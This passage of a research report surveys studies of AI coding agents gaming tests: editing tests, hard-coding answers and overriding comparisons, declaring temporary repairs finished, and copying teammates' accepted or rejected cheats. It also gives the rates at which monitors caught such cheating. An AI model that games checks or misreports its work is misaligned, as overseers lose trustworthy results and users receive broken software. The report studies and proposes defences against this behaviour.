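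*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests so that an agent could pass only by breaking its instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 broke them to pass on 76% of one set of tasks drawn from real software projects, but on only 2.9% of a similar set of short contest problems. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote special answers for the tests or made every comparison count as equal.

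GPT-5's cheating on one set of contest problems fell from 92% to 1% when it was clearly told to stop and report a flawed test. On the project tasks, letting it hand the problem to a person cut its cheating from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, but the agents then did worse on ordinary tasks because they could not use the tests to find their mistakes. Automated monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42–65% on the project tasks.

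These tasks were artificial, because honest work could never pass, and the models are now more than a year old. Agents have much less reason to cheat on ordinary tasks. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) screened 504 steps of routine coding and found no case where an agent had marked a test to be skipped, or where its version of the tests passed while the original tests failed. The screen was narrow and would not have caught every form of cheating. Real projects also contain wrong tests, so an agent may face the same choice there as in the experiments.

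Agents can also weaken a check without trying to cheat, because they write many of the tests themselves. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that in real software projects, 36% of agents' test updates added mocks, compared with 26% of other test updates. A mock is a stand-in for another part of the system, such as a database. If the mock behaves differently from the real part, the tests can pass and the program can still fail in use, much as CrowdStrike's validator approved a rule that the real sensor could not handle. Meta's AI reviewer counts added tests as a sign that a change is safe. New tests can't break a running service, but poor ones can help a later fault get through. Meta does bar runbooks with "test" in their names from automatic merging.

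An agent repairing a live system can satisfy a check by removing the symptom. If a queue of orders is stuck, for example, emptying it clears the alarm but loses the orders. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 faults in working applications, including an online shop. After each repair, the test kept traffic running for three minutes and also restarted the affected service or triggered the fault again. It checked that the data was intact and that the agent had stayed within its limits. The best agent passed 64.3% of the time. Some failed repairs were working when the agent declared the job finished but broke down later. The longer check would catch a temporary repair like this whatever the agent had intended. Many failures were honest misdiagnoses, so the failure rate does not measure how often agents cheat, but the conditions were much closer to real operations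 than those in the impossible tests.

### How one accepted cheat can spread

Agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's code, so a false approval may influence later changes. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 20,111 agent sessions and the kind of faulty test that Zhong and colleagues devised. The instructions always forbade writing special answers for the tests.

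Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record that showed each member's code and whether the automated tests had accepted it. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Part of this gap may arise because agents cheat more on some problems than on others, so an agent with a cheating teammate was more likely to cheat anyway.

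Vaid removed that difficulty by planting the cheats in the record. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in the main model, from 9% to 86% in a second, and from 17% to 58% in a third. The starting rate of 44% was high partly because Vaid had told the agents that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, which was enough by itself to make many of them cheat.

A rejected cheat may still lead other agents to cheat. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, a miss rate of less than 1%. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always labeled "rejected", 59 cheated themselves. No honest solution could pass the faulty test, and the rejected code showed agents a solution that would. The formula N × p × m treats the fault rate p as fixed, but here correctly blocked changes seem to have raised it. The same reviewer would probably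 have caught most of the new cheats, so the immediate effect is extra work for the gate.

An honest agent's warning to the team about the faulty test was less effective once the record showed the cheat as accepted. After the warning, 82% of agents cheated in that case, compared with 20% when the record did not label the cheat. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it has passed tests that the agents cannot see. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help.

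On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted earlier in the session went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% baseline. An operator could therefore limit the spread of cheating by starting each task in a new session.

Models differed greatly, even those from the same maker, so a company can't infer from the maker's name how a model will behave in its own system. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 sessions in which it saw an accepted cheat. But in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 often copied cheats from a teammate's code, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 hardly ever did.

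Vaid's tasks were all programming problems with one faulty test, and most of the first cheats were planted, so the 94% is not an estimate for agents in real use. But real agents do learn from accepted code, because they read a company's existing programs for examples. Under a rule like RADAR's 60-day record, a change that games a test and causes no visible incident would also count in its runbook's favour and could help raise the runbook's daily cap. To prevent this, a company could have people read a random sample of merged changes and remove any cheats they find from the record.
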